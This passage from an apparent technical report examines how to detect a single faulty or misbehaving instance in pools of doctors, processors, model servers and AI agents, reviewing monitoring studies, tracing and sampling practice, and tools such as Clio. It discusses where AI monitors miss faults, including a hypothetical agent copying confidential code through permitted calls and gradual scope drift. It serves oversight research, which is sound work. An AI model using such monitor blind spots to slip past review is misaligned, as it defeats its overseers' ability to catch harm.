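Shipman's average of nine confirmed victims a year would not cross any of these limits in a single year. But five years of data from a list of 2,000 patients amount to 10,000 patient-years, so the third row applies, and 45 extra deaths would easily exceed its limit. A total for a whole practice is a poor substitute for a doctor's own figures, because one partner in a practice with 10,000 patients could cause 20 extra deaths a year and the total would stay within that row's limits.

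With 99% limits, about 45 of England's 9,000 practices would cross the upper line each year by chance alone. The actual number would be higher because of overdispersion, which affects funnel plots as it does proportion charts.

A funnel plot suits a pool whose instances make very different numbers of calls. At the example pool's normal denial rate of 1%, an instance with one denial in two calls has a 50% denial rate, but about 2% of ordinary two-call instances would match it. An instance with ten denials in 200 calls has a denial rate of 5%, which only about one in 25,000 ordinary 200-call instances would reach.

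### Did hindsight choose the test?

The statisticians knew what Shipman had done before they chose their methods. They looked at deaths among older patients because he had killed older patients. Someone who tries enough tests on a known murderer's records will find one that gives an early alarm, but the date of that alarm is weak evidence of how early the test would detect another murderer.

Spiegelhalter and Best accept part of this objection, saying that nobody knows how many innocent doctors would have crossed the threshold in 1985, and that some might have done so because they cared for dying patients at home. The Imperial pilot dealt with another part by applying one rule to every doctor and setting the thresholds from estimated rates of detection and false alarms. But its data contained only one known murderer, so the 97% detection rate is an estimate of how often the charts would detect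 a statistical rise in mortality. The share of murderers they would detect remains unknown.

The method has also worked on data that involve no well-known offender. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran risk-adjusted sequential tests on 23,020 bypass operations and compared the results with hospitals' public reports. The tests flagged all five yearly results that the reports identified as outliers, and wrongly flagged one of the other 80. However, all five came from two hospitals, and the public reports are only another assessment of mortality, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a full investigation.

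Spiegelhalter and Best's main reply is that the charts are a "screening tool". They say an alarm should lead to a cautious investigation in several stages, since they expect most alarms to come from bad data or unusual patients. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar "risk-based" approach, in which regulators concentrate inspections where they seem most useful. A test chosen with hindsight can still be good enough to decide whose records to read first, but it would be a poor basis for suspending a doctor.

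### Processors that compute wrong answers

Most software assumes that a processor either works correctly or stops. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) found that this was not always true of the servers in Google's data centres. Some cores, the units within a processor that execute instructions, occasionally produced wrong results and kept running. These "mercurial" cores were extremely rare, but Google had enough servers to notice the disruption. Manufacturing tests had missed the defects, and a small change in a program could make a core much more or less reliable.

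The general name for such errors is *silent data corruption*. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021) tested hundreds of thousands of machines for it at Facebook (now Meta) and found hundreds of faulty processors, or roughly one machine in a thousand. Earlier studies, which injected artificial faults or considered radiation, had suggested a rate of about one in a million.

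In one case, files went missing from a database. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped any file of size zero. One machine sometimes calculated a size of zero for a file that was not empty, so the software never wrote that file out. The losses seemed random because the work was spread over many machines.

Engineers first identified the machine responsible by turning on logging for every machine at every step. Its system logs and health monitoring showed no sign of a problem. They then reduced the workload to a single thread and found that the errors came from core 59 alone, and only for certain numbers. The core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². To find the faulty instruction, the engineers cut a program of 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60 lines. They ran this short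 test on other machines and found more with the same defect.

The fleet's error rates could not have revealed core 59, because they count only the errors that hardware reports, and core 59 reported none. Its silent errors added nothing to the total, the maximum or even its own machine's count. This is the situation described earlier in which a metric contains no evidence of a change, so a better statistic would not have helped. Dixit and colleagues had to create a new measurement by giving machines problems with known answers. They describe three ways to do this:

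- Test machines that are already out of service for maintenance, which costs little but reaches only some of the fleet.
- Take every machine out of service on a schedule, for example every 15 days, which covers the fleet but costs working time.
- Run very short tests alongside normal work, which avoids downtime but requires care not to disturb that work.

Where a metric does capture the errors, their distribution can show that a few units are responsible. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on reliable data storage, describes a study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 computers. On average, only about one byte in a billion was corrupt, which looks negligible, but the 500 errors came from just 100 computers. If all the computers had been equally prone to error, the errors would have been spread across about 460 of them.

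*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that processors and AI accelerators still silently corrupt data in service, despite extensive testing. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives Meta's estimates that about one machine in 1,000 is affected and that a large AI training run has a silent error every one to two weeks.

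The same paper reports that Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 graphics processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At Meta's estimated rate, a run of that length would have about four to eight silent errors. A chart of interruptions would show the failures engineers already knew about and omit the silent ones, which may do more damage. Processors in a training run repeatedly combine their results, so a wrong value from one can end up in the shared weights.

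One defence is to build a check into the calculation. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* describes adding checksums to matrix operations, which make up most of a language model's computation. If the result doesn't match its checksum, the software can detect the error even though the hardware reported nothing.

### Gray failure

Sometimes a system's own monitor reports that it is healthy while at least one user, which may be other software, finds it unhealthy. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) call this a gray failure in *Gray Failure*, a study of incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In their experience, such failures cause most cloud incidents. In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still gave subtle faults of this kind as the usual cause of major breakdowns.

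A common cause is a health check that tests the wrong thing. Many systems send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show that they are running. If the part that handles requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the monitor reports a healthy system while customers get no answers. In one type of incident at Azure, virtual machines lost their network connections, but their heartbeats still reached the monitor by a different route, so no repair began until a customer complained.

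Automatic restarts can make failures worse. One Azure storage server was almost out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that distributed the work. The server received more data, crashed and restarted, and then looked healthy enough to be sent more. When a monitor finally removed it, the load moved to other servers, which began to fail in the same way. A pool that replaces every failed instance with a new one can have the same problem, because each new instance has no record of earlier failures and may meet the same fault.

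Averages also understate a gray failure when one job depends on many components. Suppose one server in 100 is faulty and each job divides its work among 20 instances placed at random. The fault then affects 1% of instances but 18% of jobs.

Huang and colleagues recommend that operators measure what users experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers, and combine reports from many observers. Engineers can rarely tell from a single lost packet which switch dropped it, but they can find the switch by plotting thousands of reports against the layout of the network. Engineers at Azure found overloaded storage by grouping reports of disk failures in this way. Huang later developed Panorama, software that turns a system's ordinary components into observers of one another.

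In a pool of agents, a completed task is like a server's heartbeat signal in that it shows the instance is running but not that its work is sound. An instance can fix a failing test, submit its change and exit normally, and a colleague who receives the change may then find that it broke something else. An operator can collect colleagues' complaints, link each one to the instance that made the change, and chart them by grouping key.

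### From doctors and processors to AI instances

Risk adjustment can be applied to agents with little change. In the mixed pool described earlier, the denial rate is 0.5% for test repairs and 3% for software upgrades. About one ordinary test repair in 7,500 would have three or more denials in 20 calls, compared with about one ordinary upgrade in 50. An instance with three denials in 20 calls therefore deserves a look if it was repairing tests, but not if it was upgrading software. The nursing-home problem also applies to agents. If instances often misbehave during upgrades, that misbehaviour becomes part of the expected rate, and the adjustment hides it.

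The advice to rely on the permission system's records rather than an instance's own account has a medical parallel. Shipman could write a false cause on a death certificate, but the death would still appear in the national register.

AI instances differ from these two cases most in how briefly they last. Shipman practised for more than two decades, long enough for evidence to accumulate on a chart. Core 59 was still in its machine when engineers arrived, and it returned the same wrong answer every time they repeated the calculation. An AI instance has usually ended before anyone suspects it, but an operator who kept its full transcript can restart copies from the same point, which is impossible with a doctor.

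A language model's output varies by chance, so one rerun is weak evidence. If an act recurs in 5% of reruns, 20 reruns have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and 60 have a 95% chance. A few reruns without the act are therefore not enough to rule out a problem with the model.

Changing one condition at a time helps to locate the cause. If the fault appears only on the original server, the hardware or software there is suspect. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 lay in the systems that ran its models, not in the models' weights. A rerun on another server would not reproduce such a fault if it were confined to the original one, so the operator needs a record of where each instance ran. If the fault appears on every server but disappears when the operator removes a web page from the context, the page probably triggered it. If the fault persists after both changes, the weights or the remaining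 instructions are more likely causes.

A rerun only approximates the original. Files and websites may have changed, and the operator can't let a copy send a real email or delete a real database again. Simulated tools may respond differently from the real ones, and the copy's run can then diverge from the original within a few steps. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model. If the operator kept only part of the transcript, investigators who find nothing wrong still can't be sure that nothing was, which was also the West Sussex reviewers' problem with their 39 thin files.

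## Controlled experiments on agents and model servers

In the cases from medicine and data centres, investigators started with a harmful member that someone had already noticed. Researchers who inject faults into their own agents know in advance which runs are faulty, so they can count missed detections as well as false alarms.

### Comparing each run with the rest of the fleet

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an early version of an auditing system. In each run, the system read ten financial documents from a fictional company, extracted figures and cross-checked them. The researchers created documents for 120 companies. For 100 of these, they made a second version with one injected error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs.

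Some monitors compared each document with the others in the same run, and others compared a whole run with the rest of the fleet. Most of them used z-scores, which measure distance from the mean in standard deviations. For the fleet comparison, the researchers left the run under test out of the mean and standard deviation:

zᵣ = (xᵣ − x̄₋ᵣ)/s₋ᵣ.

Here xᵣ is the run's own value, and x̄₋ᵣ and s₋ᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of all the other runs.

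For example, if five runs have 9, 10, 10, 11 and 20 errors, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The run with 20 errors then has a z-score of only 1.8, which is below a threshold of two. The other four runs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so that run's leave-one-out score is about 12.

However extreme a value is, its ordinary z-score in a group of n can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten documents. Boston and colleagues used ordinary z-scores within runs and set the threshold of one timing monitor at three, so that monitor could never have raised an alarm on a run of ten documents. The published totals include no findings from it.

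Leave-one-out scores can also miss faults. If a sixth run also has 20 errors, each of the two bad runs is in the other's comparison group, and both scores fall back to 1.8. The method can't detect a fault that affects every run equally, because the comparison group has the same fault.

The auditing system had two faults of that kind. It read every document as an invoice, and its cross-checking stage received no other documents to compare. A rule-based monitor that checked the extracted fields produced about 46 findings in every run, with or without an injected error.

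The fleet monitors were less consistent and raised alarms in 41% of runs. Boston and colleagues attribute this to indirect effects of the two faults, which made the completeness of the extracted data and the time spent in each stage vary from run to run. Chance may explain some of the alarms. The completeness monitor flagged 23 runs, and about five of 220 would cross its threshold if the scores were normally distributed.

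None of the monitors distinguished the 100 runs with injected errors from the matching clean runs. One monitor raised a serious alarm in every run, but this was because the simulator had mistakenly counted hidden files as documents. The study's main weakness is that it covers a single system whose built-in faults outweighed everything else, so it cannot show how well leave-one-out scores would find one bad run in a pool that otherwise works.

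### Checking each step of a run

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, collected 2,823 agent runs using three small open models and one commercial model. Most of the faults were injected. They included endless loops, cascades of tool errors, changes of goal and corrupted tool results.

The main monitor learned from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as its wording, the model's uncertainty and the tool it called. It kept a separate cumulative sum (CUSUM) of prediction errors for each of three types of measurement and raised an alarm when any sum crossed a threshold. Averaging the errors across all measurements would have diluted a change in the model's uncertainty alone, because only four measurements covered it.

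Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected between 48% and 100% of loops. It detected at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, because the agent kept behaving normally.

Dubey also tested a simple structural check of whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the injected context corruption and 44% of loops, but none of the other injected faults. It flagged 218 runs in total, 215 of them within one step of the fault's onset.

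By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 1,825 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.16%, or 16 false alarms an hour in the example pool. The check still suits short-lived instances because it can act on a single step and needs no baseline. It can't detect a false number in a valid format.

The CUSUM monitor needs more time to detect a fault. Dubey applied it to 1,882 runs from another research project and grouped the failures by how many steps remained after the fault began. With at least nine steps left, the monitor detected 51% of failures, compared with 17% for a method that judged each step separately. Neither method detected any of the failures with three or fewer steps left, which made up 61% of the total. The monitor's overall detection rate was only 4.8%, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

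Natural failures were harder to study because there were so few. In 30 runs with no injected fault and with the model set to produce more random output, 11 failed. Seven of those ended without an answer, and a check for a missing answer caught them all. Three contained an invented count, and the statistical monitors caught one of them.

Dubey then planned a larger study of fabrication and fixed the analysis in advance. The plan required at least ten fabrications, but 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim about detection. Reaching ten at that rate would have taken about 275 runs. The monitor also flagged 36% of the healthy runs, even with a baseline from runs at the same setting.

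Dubey deliberately provoked 26 fabrications, and checks that recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results caught all of them. That set of runs included only two healthy ones, too few to build a baseline for the statistical monitor.

### Combining the metrics of several agents

Several agents often work on one task, and a fault may affect how they work together. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) looked for faults in the combined log of all the agents in an application. The study covered seven applications, including a trip planner, and recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each.

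The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal logs and reconstruct them. Unfamiliar logs usually produce larger reconstruction errors, so a large error triggers an alarm. One network uses execution metrics such as duration, token counts and tool calls. Another uses numerical representations of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

Each test contained 200 logs, half of them faulty. The researchers injected some faults through hostile instructions or false data. For hallucination (false or unsupported output) and bias, they built applications that tended to bring out the model's own errors. The table gives the combined detector's results.

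| Fault | Faulty logs flagged | Normal logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Hostile or false content in the user's request (mean of three tests) | 84% | 24% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% |
| False data in the agents' database | 61% | 65% |

On average, the detector flagged 76.8% of faulty logs and 26.7% of normal ones. In the database test it did worse than guessing, although its text network alone flagged 71% of the faulty logs and 28% of the normal ones. The execution metrics hardly distinguished the two groups, so adding them made detection worse.

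These error rates would be unmanageable in the example pool, where a rate of 26.7% would produce 2,670 false alarms an hour. Solomon and colleagues added a language model that reviewed the alarms and removed about 60% of the false ones, which would still leave more than 1,000 an hour. They had chosen the threshold using data in which half the logs were faulty. An operator who expects one bad instance in 10,000 would need a much stricter threshold, and the published results don't show how many faults a stricter threshold would catch.

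The detector also needs retraining after some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on agents using one model flagged 75% of healthy runs when the same tasks ran on another model, and was little better than chance at ranking faulty runs above healthy ones. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a faulty run above a healthy one about 88% of the time.

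### Testing a model server against a reference

Agents depend on model servers, and a server may run the wrong model or run the right one incorrectly. Repeating a request and comparing the answers doesn't reliably detect either fault. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always chose the most likely next word. Computers round numbers during addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

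Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole distributions of responses instead. Their test takes responses to the same prompts from a trusted copy P and a server Q, and counts the positions at which two responses have the same character or token. If A is the average count for a pair of responses, the distance between the two sources is

A(P,P) + A(Q,Q) − 2A(P,Q).

If the sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

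In simulations with about 250 responses from each source, the test detected watermarks and lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory, at a median rate of 77.4% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that would affect responses, so there was little independent evidence to check these results against.

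Passing the test is also weak evidence that a server is sound. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, can detect some faults from a single response. It uses the fact that a server's random choices are reproducible if the verifier knows the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. For each token i, the server adds random noise gᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ and chooses the token with the largest value of

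ℓᵢ + Tgᵢ,

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The verifier runs the finished response through a trusted copy of the model with the same noise. At each position, it measures how far the server's token falls below the verifier's preferred one. The gap is zero if they agree, as they do for more than 98% of tokens on a correct server.

The experiments covered three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to identify almost perfectly a model whose weights had been reduced to four bits. Reducing the precision of the model's short-term memory had a smaller effect, which usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A related method that compares the model's internal values needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit weights, but it requires the server to save extra data.

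Token-DiFR requires the model's weights and the random seed. An operator that runs its own open-weight model can have both, but an outside customer of a closed model can't use the method.

Grouping correct servers with different hardware into one baseline made faults harder to find. For one of the three models, this wider baseline hid a small temperature change and a bug that made the server choose between the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Comparing servers with the same hardware and software made both faults detectable again. So did statistics that gave more weight to rare, large gaps, because an average over all tokens dilutes a bug that affects only one in 100.

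### One bad server in a pooled sample

A customer usually can't choose which server answers a request, so a test sample may mix responses from many servers. The same problem arises when a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that this random mixing can make the substitution harder for an audit to detect.

Gao and colleagues' test becomes much weaker when only some of the responses come from a different model. If that share is ρ, the distance from the reference is ρ² times the distance between the two models. One bad server in ten gives 1% of the full distance, and one in 100 gives 0.01%.

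*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response per prompt from the server and ranks it among 100 responses from a trusted copy of the model. If the models match, all ranks are equally likely. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to a different model, but their main performance measure averages over all shares from zero to 100%. A test can therefore score well on that measure and still miss a single bad server among 20.

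The most direct evidence on small shares comes from *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies. Its method scores how unlikely each response is under the advertised model. It adjusts the scores for differences that affect all responses, such as temperature, then counts the responses whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. This is a threshold count of responses instead of instances.

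The researchers collected 143,955 responses and mixed responses from substitute models with genuine ones. None of the 26 honest endpoints had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The next table gives the chance of detecting a substitute from 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute model | Maximum response length | 5% of requests substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
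| Previous release, from an outside provider | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Model from another family | 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Model from another family | 400 tokens | 94% | 100% | 100% |

A very different model can therefore be detected even at a 5% share, while a close relative can go undetected at 25%. The researchers, whose own method competes with the two earlier tests, adapted those tests and calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. Neither test then detected a 10% substitution by the main substitute.

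The study did not test shares below 5%. With one bad server in 100, about 13% of 200-request samples would include no response from that server, and with one in 1,000, 82% would include none.

An operator can avoid most of this dilution by testing each server separately. Suppose one of 100 servers has four-bit weights. Token-DiFR would need about 300 tokens from each server, or 30,000 in total. In a pooled average, the shift would be a hundredth as large, so the operator would need about 10,000 times as many tokens, or three million. Separate tests at a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about one server in 100, and a second test could usually clear it. Karvonen and colleagues caution that, with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, Token-DiFR verifies the batch as a whole, not each response.

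### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Monitoring begins after deployment, when a rare behaviour may already have done harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from a test much smaller than deployment. They relied on a query's *elicitation probability*, which is its chance of producing a harmful response. This chance is usually above zero even for a query that got a safe response when tested.

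The method estimates this probability for each test query and looks at the highest values. It converts each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. Extending the line forecasts the score of the riskiest of n queries, even when n is far larger than the number of queries tested.

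For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four versions of Claude. The models produced the behaviour without an injected fault. With 900 test queries and 90,000 simulated deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

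The forecasts by Jones and colleagues could help an operator estimate the base rate. They also give the chance of at least one harmful response across many queries. This calculation follows the same reasoning as the formula for random review, but uses a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues did not build a monitor, so their study has no detection or false-alarm rate.

The main weakness is the assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A new type of task or a new group of users can make that assumption false. The researchers also measured the probability of particular harmful outputs, so they had to know which outputs to look for. In an agent pool, where harm may result from a long series of individually harmless calls, that probability would be much harder to estimate.

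### What injected faults leave out

Injected faults give researchers reliable labels, but a detection rate applies only to the faults they chose. The structural check detected 46% of context corruption faults and none of several other types, so its average detection rate depends on how many of each type the researchers injected, and nobody knows what the proportions will be in future misbehaviour.

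Researchers also tend to inject faults that begin abruptly. Dubey's monitors caught 66% to 86% of sudden goal changes in four of five sets of runs, but none of the monitors that relied on detecting surprising steps caught slow drift. If an agent gradually takes on more than its task requires, its behaviour might look more like slow drift than a sudden change.

Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with Shipman, because Dubey wrote some checks after reading failed runs. Dubey then froze the checks and tested them on 120 new runs. A check of totals had caught 60% of failures and still caught 54% in the new runs, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. This is good evidence that the check works on new examples of familiar failures, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch unfamiliar ones.

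Data labelled by other people provide a better test. Dubey applied the statistical monitor to 604 runs from an outside benchmark that labels agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. It detected 31% of the unsafe runs. The rate was 51% for runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% for those involving inaccurate information. The monitor was therefore much better at detecting unsafe actions than unsafe text. However, the benchmark's labels also cover only misbehaviour that its designers had thought of.

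None of these studies directly varied the size of a pool or the lifetime of its instances. *API-TAIL* comes closest to testing pool size, because a bad server that handles 5% of requests is like one bad server in a pool of 20. Dubey's comparison of runs by the number of steps left after a fault comes closest to testing lifetime, but Dubey sorted existing runs rather than shortening them, so the runs with few steps left may also have differed in other ways.

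Researchers could use recorded runs to measure separately how much dilution and short lifetimes lower each detector's detection rate. They could cut the same runs off after 5, 10 or 20 steps and place one faulty run among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 healthy ones, while holding the number of false alarms per hour constant.

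## What operators measure in deployed systems

Operators of deployed agents, unlike experimenters, have no labels for faulty runs and must work with whatever their monitoring software records and keeps.

### One run through a monitoring system

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, hosts customers' agents on its AgentCore service. Suppose the software company in the example runs its coding agents there. One of its programs sends AgentCore a request, called an *invocation*, and an instance spends six minutes repairing a test before it returns a result. AgentCore records the work as part of a *session*, which is roughly one conversation with an agent.

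Monitoring software collects three kinds of data. *Metrics* are numbers tracked over time, such as invocations per minute. *Logs* are timestamped entries about single events. *Traces* link the steps of one piece of work and record each step as a *span*, which gives the operation, its start time and its duration.

AWS's *AgentCore generated runtime observability data* lists what the service can record about a run. The general metrics, which the service batches every minute, cover invocations, sessions, errors and response times. Only some of the more detailed data identify the session.

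| Data | Contents | Session identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-usage metrics | Processor and memory use each minute, by account, agent and endpoint | No |
| Usage logs | Processor and memory use each second | Yes |
| Spans | Response time and error type for each invocation | Yes |
| Application logs | Text of each request and response | Yes |

The company has to turn on the spans and logs itself, and the standard span covers the whole invocation, not the individual 20 tool calls inside it. If the permission system denies all 20 calls but the instance still returns an answer, AgentCore counts no failed invocation. To chart denied calls, the company would have to add its own metrics and spans to the agent's code, which AWS allows.

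OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for data about an agent's operations. A span can record identifiers for the agent and the conversation, the model requested, the model that responded, and the number of tokens used. Each tool call has its own span. Recording prompts and outputs is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal information. By default, a trace therefore shows the order and duration of an agent's steps but not the text the model read or wrote.

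Data can also arrive late. AWS warns that resource usage data can be delayed by up to 60 minutes, and in that time the example pool replaces all its instances ten times. Other data are lost. The metrics software merges events into one-minute totals, a sampler discards some traces, and the storage system deletes logs when their retention period ends.

### Identifiers in metrics and traces

Using an instance identifier as a metric label creates a new series for every instance. If the system records one value a minute, the series for a six-minute instance holds about six values and never receives another. In a log or trace, the identifier is only one more field in an entry that the system stores anyway. Operators therefore often leave the identifier out of metrics and keep it in traces, and AWS's resource data is divided the same way.

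An agent identifier usually doesn't identify a single instance. OpenTelemetry's examples of agents include a configured assistant called "Math Tutor", and AWS's agent identifier refers to the deployed agent, so thousands of instances could share one identifier. The agent identifier works well for grouping instances, but a session or conversation identifier comes much closer to identifying an individual instance.

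When a metric triggers an alarm, the operator knows which minute it concerns and perhaps which agent, but has to use the other data to find the instance. In the example pool, about 1,170 instances are active at some point in any given minute. If the operator kept their records, sorting them by number of denied calls would quickly reveal an extreme instance.

### Choosing which traces to keep

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that in high-volume systems, 1% of the data or less can often represent the rest very accurately. This is reasonable for averages over a long enough period. A 1% sample of the example pool's calls estimates the hourly denial rate as 1% with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, and a week of samples reduces the error to 0.017 points. But, as with random review, the sample will usually miss a single unusual instance.

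With *head sampling*, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. It usually makes a random but repeatable choice based on the trace's identifier, so that it keeps or drops each trace as a whole. This method is simple and uses few resources, but it can't take the run's outcome into account, and OpenTelemetry notes that head sampling alone can't guarantee that every trace with an error is kept. If the example pool keeps 1% of traces this way, the trace of an instance with 20 denied calls has a 1% chance of being kept.

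*Tail sampling* means choosing which traces to keep once all or most of each trace is available. The company could keep the traces of every instance with at least five denials and a random 1% of the rest. Under the earlier assumptions, ordinary instances reach five denials about once every three days, so this rule would store almost exactly as many traces as the head sampler, and it would always keep the trace of the instance with 20 denials.

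A tail sampler has to hold each trace until it can decide whether to keep it. In the example pool, that means holding about 1,000 unfinished traces at any moment. OpenTelemetry says that large systems may need dozens or even hundreds of machines for this, and that a sampler that can't keep up may switch to a simpler method. A surge of activity from looping agents could cause such a switch when the traces matter most.

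A tail sampler also selects only the traces its rules describe. If an instance copies confidential code through permitted calls, its trace shows no errors and an ordinary duration, so it has the same 1% chance of being kept as under head sampling. OpenTelemetry suggests sending unsampled data to low-cost storage in case someone needs it later, which would preserve the evidence.

Both methods can keep only part of a session. In AWS's terms, a trace covers one request and its response, and a session may contain several traces. If a sampler keeps 1% of traces independently, a session with five traces has about a 5% chance of having any of them kept and almost no chance of having all five kept. Sampling by session would avoid this, but the conversation identifier isn't on OpenTelemetry's list of attributes that programs should supply early for sampling decisions, so the operator would have to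 arrange for programs to supply it.

Sampling can also affect the metrics. According to AWS's *Agent view*, the dashboard takes an agent's session counts, token use and error counts from sampled spans, and some other figures directly from the runtime. An operator who wants the maximum or a threshold count therefore needs to compute it before sampling.

Agent pools may need less sampling than operators expect. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and says systems with tens of small traces a second may not need it. The example pool produces about three traces a second, but they are large because they contain a model's text. A better way to save storage might be to keep the sequence of calls for every instance and the full text for only some.

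### Three ways to review a pool

Anthropic built Clio, which it described in 2024, to study how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and the software groups similar conversations into clusters. A model then summarizes each cluster, leaving out private details, and analysts read the summaries.

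Clio shows only clusters above a minimum size, so each summary describes something many people have in common. A summary of one customer's conversations could identify that customer even without a name, for instance if only one company is working on a particular product. The minimum also hides lone cases, because a single conversation about an unusual attack either falls below it or joins a larger cluster whose summary describes mostly ordinary work.

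Suppose a similar tool for the example pool required 100 instances per cluster. A serious breach that occurs in one run out of 100,000 would happen about 17 times a week, so collecting enough cases would take around six weeks. Even then, the breaches would appear only if the software grouped them together. Similar requests from 200 accounts could form a visible cluster in a single day, even if each request looked harmless. Clustering is therefore better at finding shared patterns than at finding one bad instance.

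Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. The first uses light statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions from the traffic. The second reasons about whether each selected session is a threat and writes an explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The system looks for problems such as tool misuse, privilege abuse, endless loops and excessive resource use. The analysis runs outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it doesn't stop an action in advance either.

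Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an agent with a tool for listing a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue, which would take 500 calls for 50,000 items. Each call may be permitted and successful, so an error metric would stay at zero, but the number of calls in the session would be very unusual. Someone still has to decide whether the user had a good reason to want the whole catalogue.

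The product was in private preview in September 2026, and Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Loops are probably among the easier problems for it to detect, because they produce many calls. Dubey's monitors, described earlier, also caught loops far more often than cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

In 2026, OpenAI described a third approach, which it uses to monitor its internal coding agents. A language model reviews whole sessions, including those with unremarkable metrics. Because the model reviews each session separately, averages across a large pool don't hide evidence of misbehaviour in a single session. But an operation spread over several sessions may look harmless in each one, and a review that starts after a session ends can't prevent the agent's actions during it.

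The three approaches would probably give different results for the instance that copies confidential code through permitted calls. A tool like Clio would remove it or cluster it with ordinary coding work. Google's first layer might not select it, since its call and error counts are not unusual. A reviewer that reads the whole session has the best chance of detecting the copying, provided the text shows that the code was confidential.

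### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of its models' responses worse in August and September 2025. In one fault, the system that distributes requests sent some short-context requests by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version of the Sonnet 4 model with a context window of a million tokens.

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. Two other faults began in late August:

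- A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to words that didn't fit, so a reply to an English question could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that selects each token exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware. The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. That share never exceeded 16% in any hour, but the choice of denominator matters, because about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

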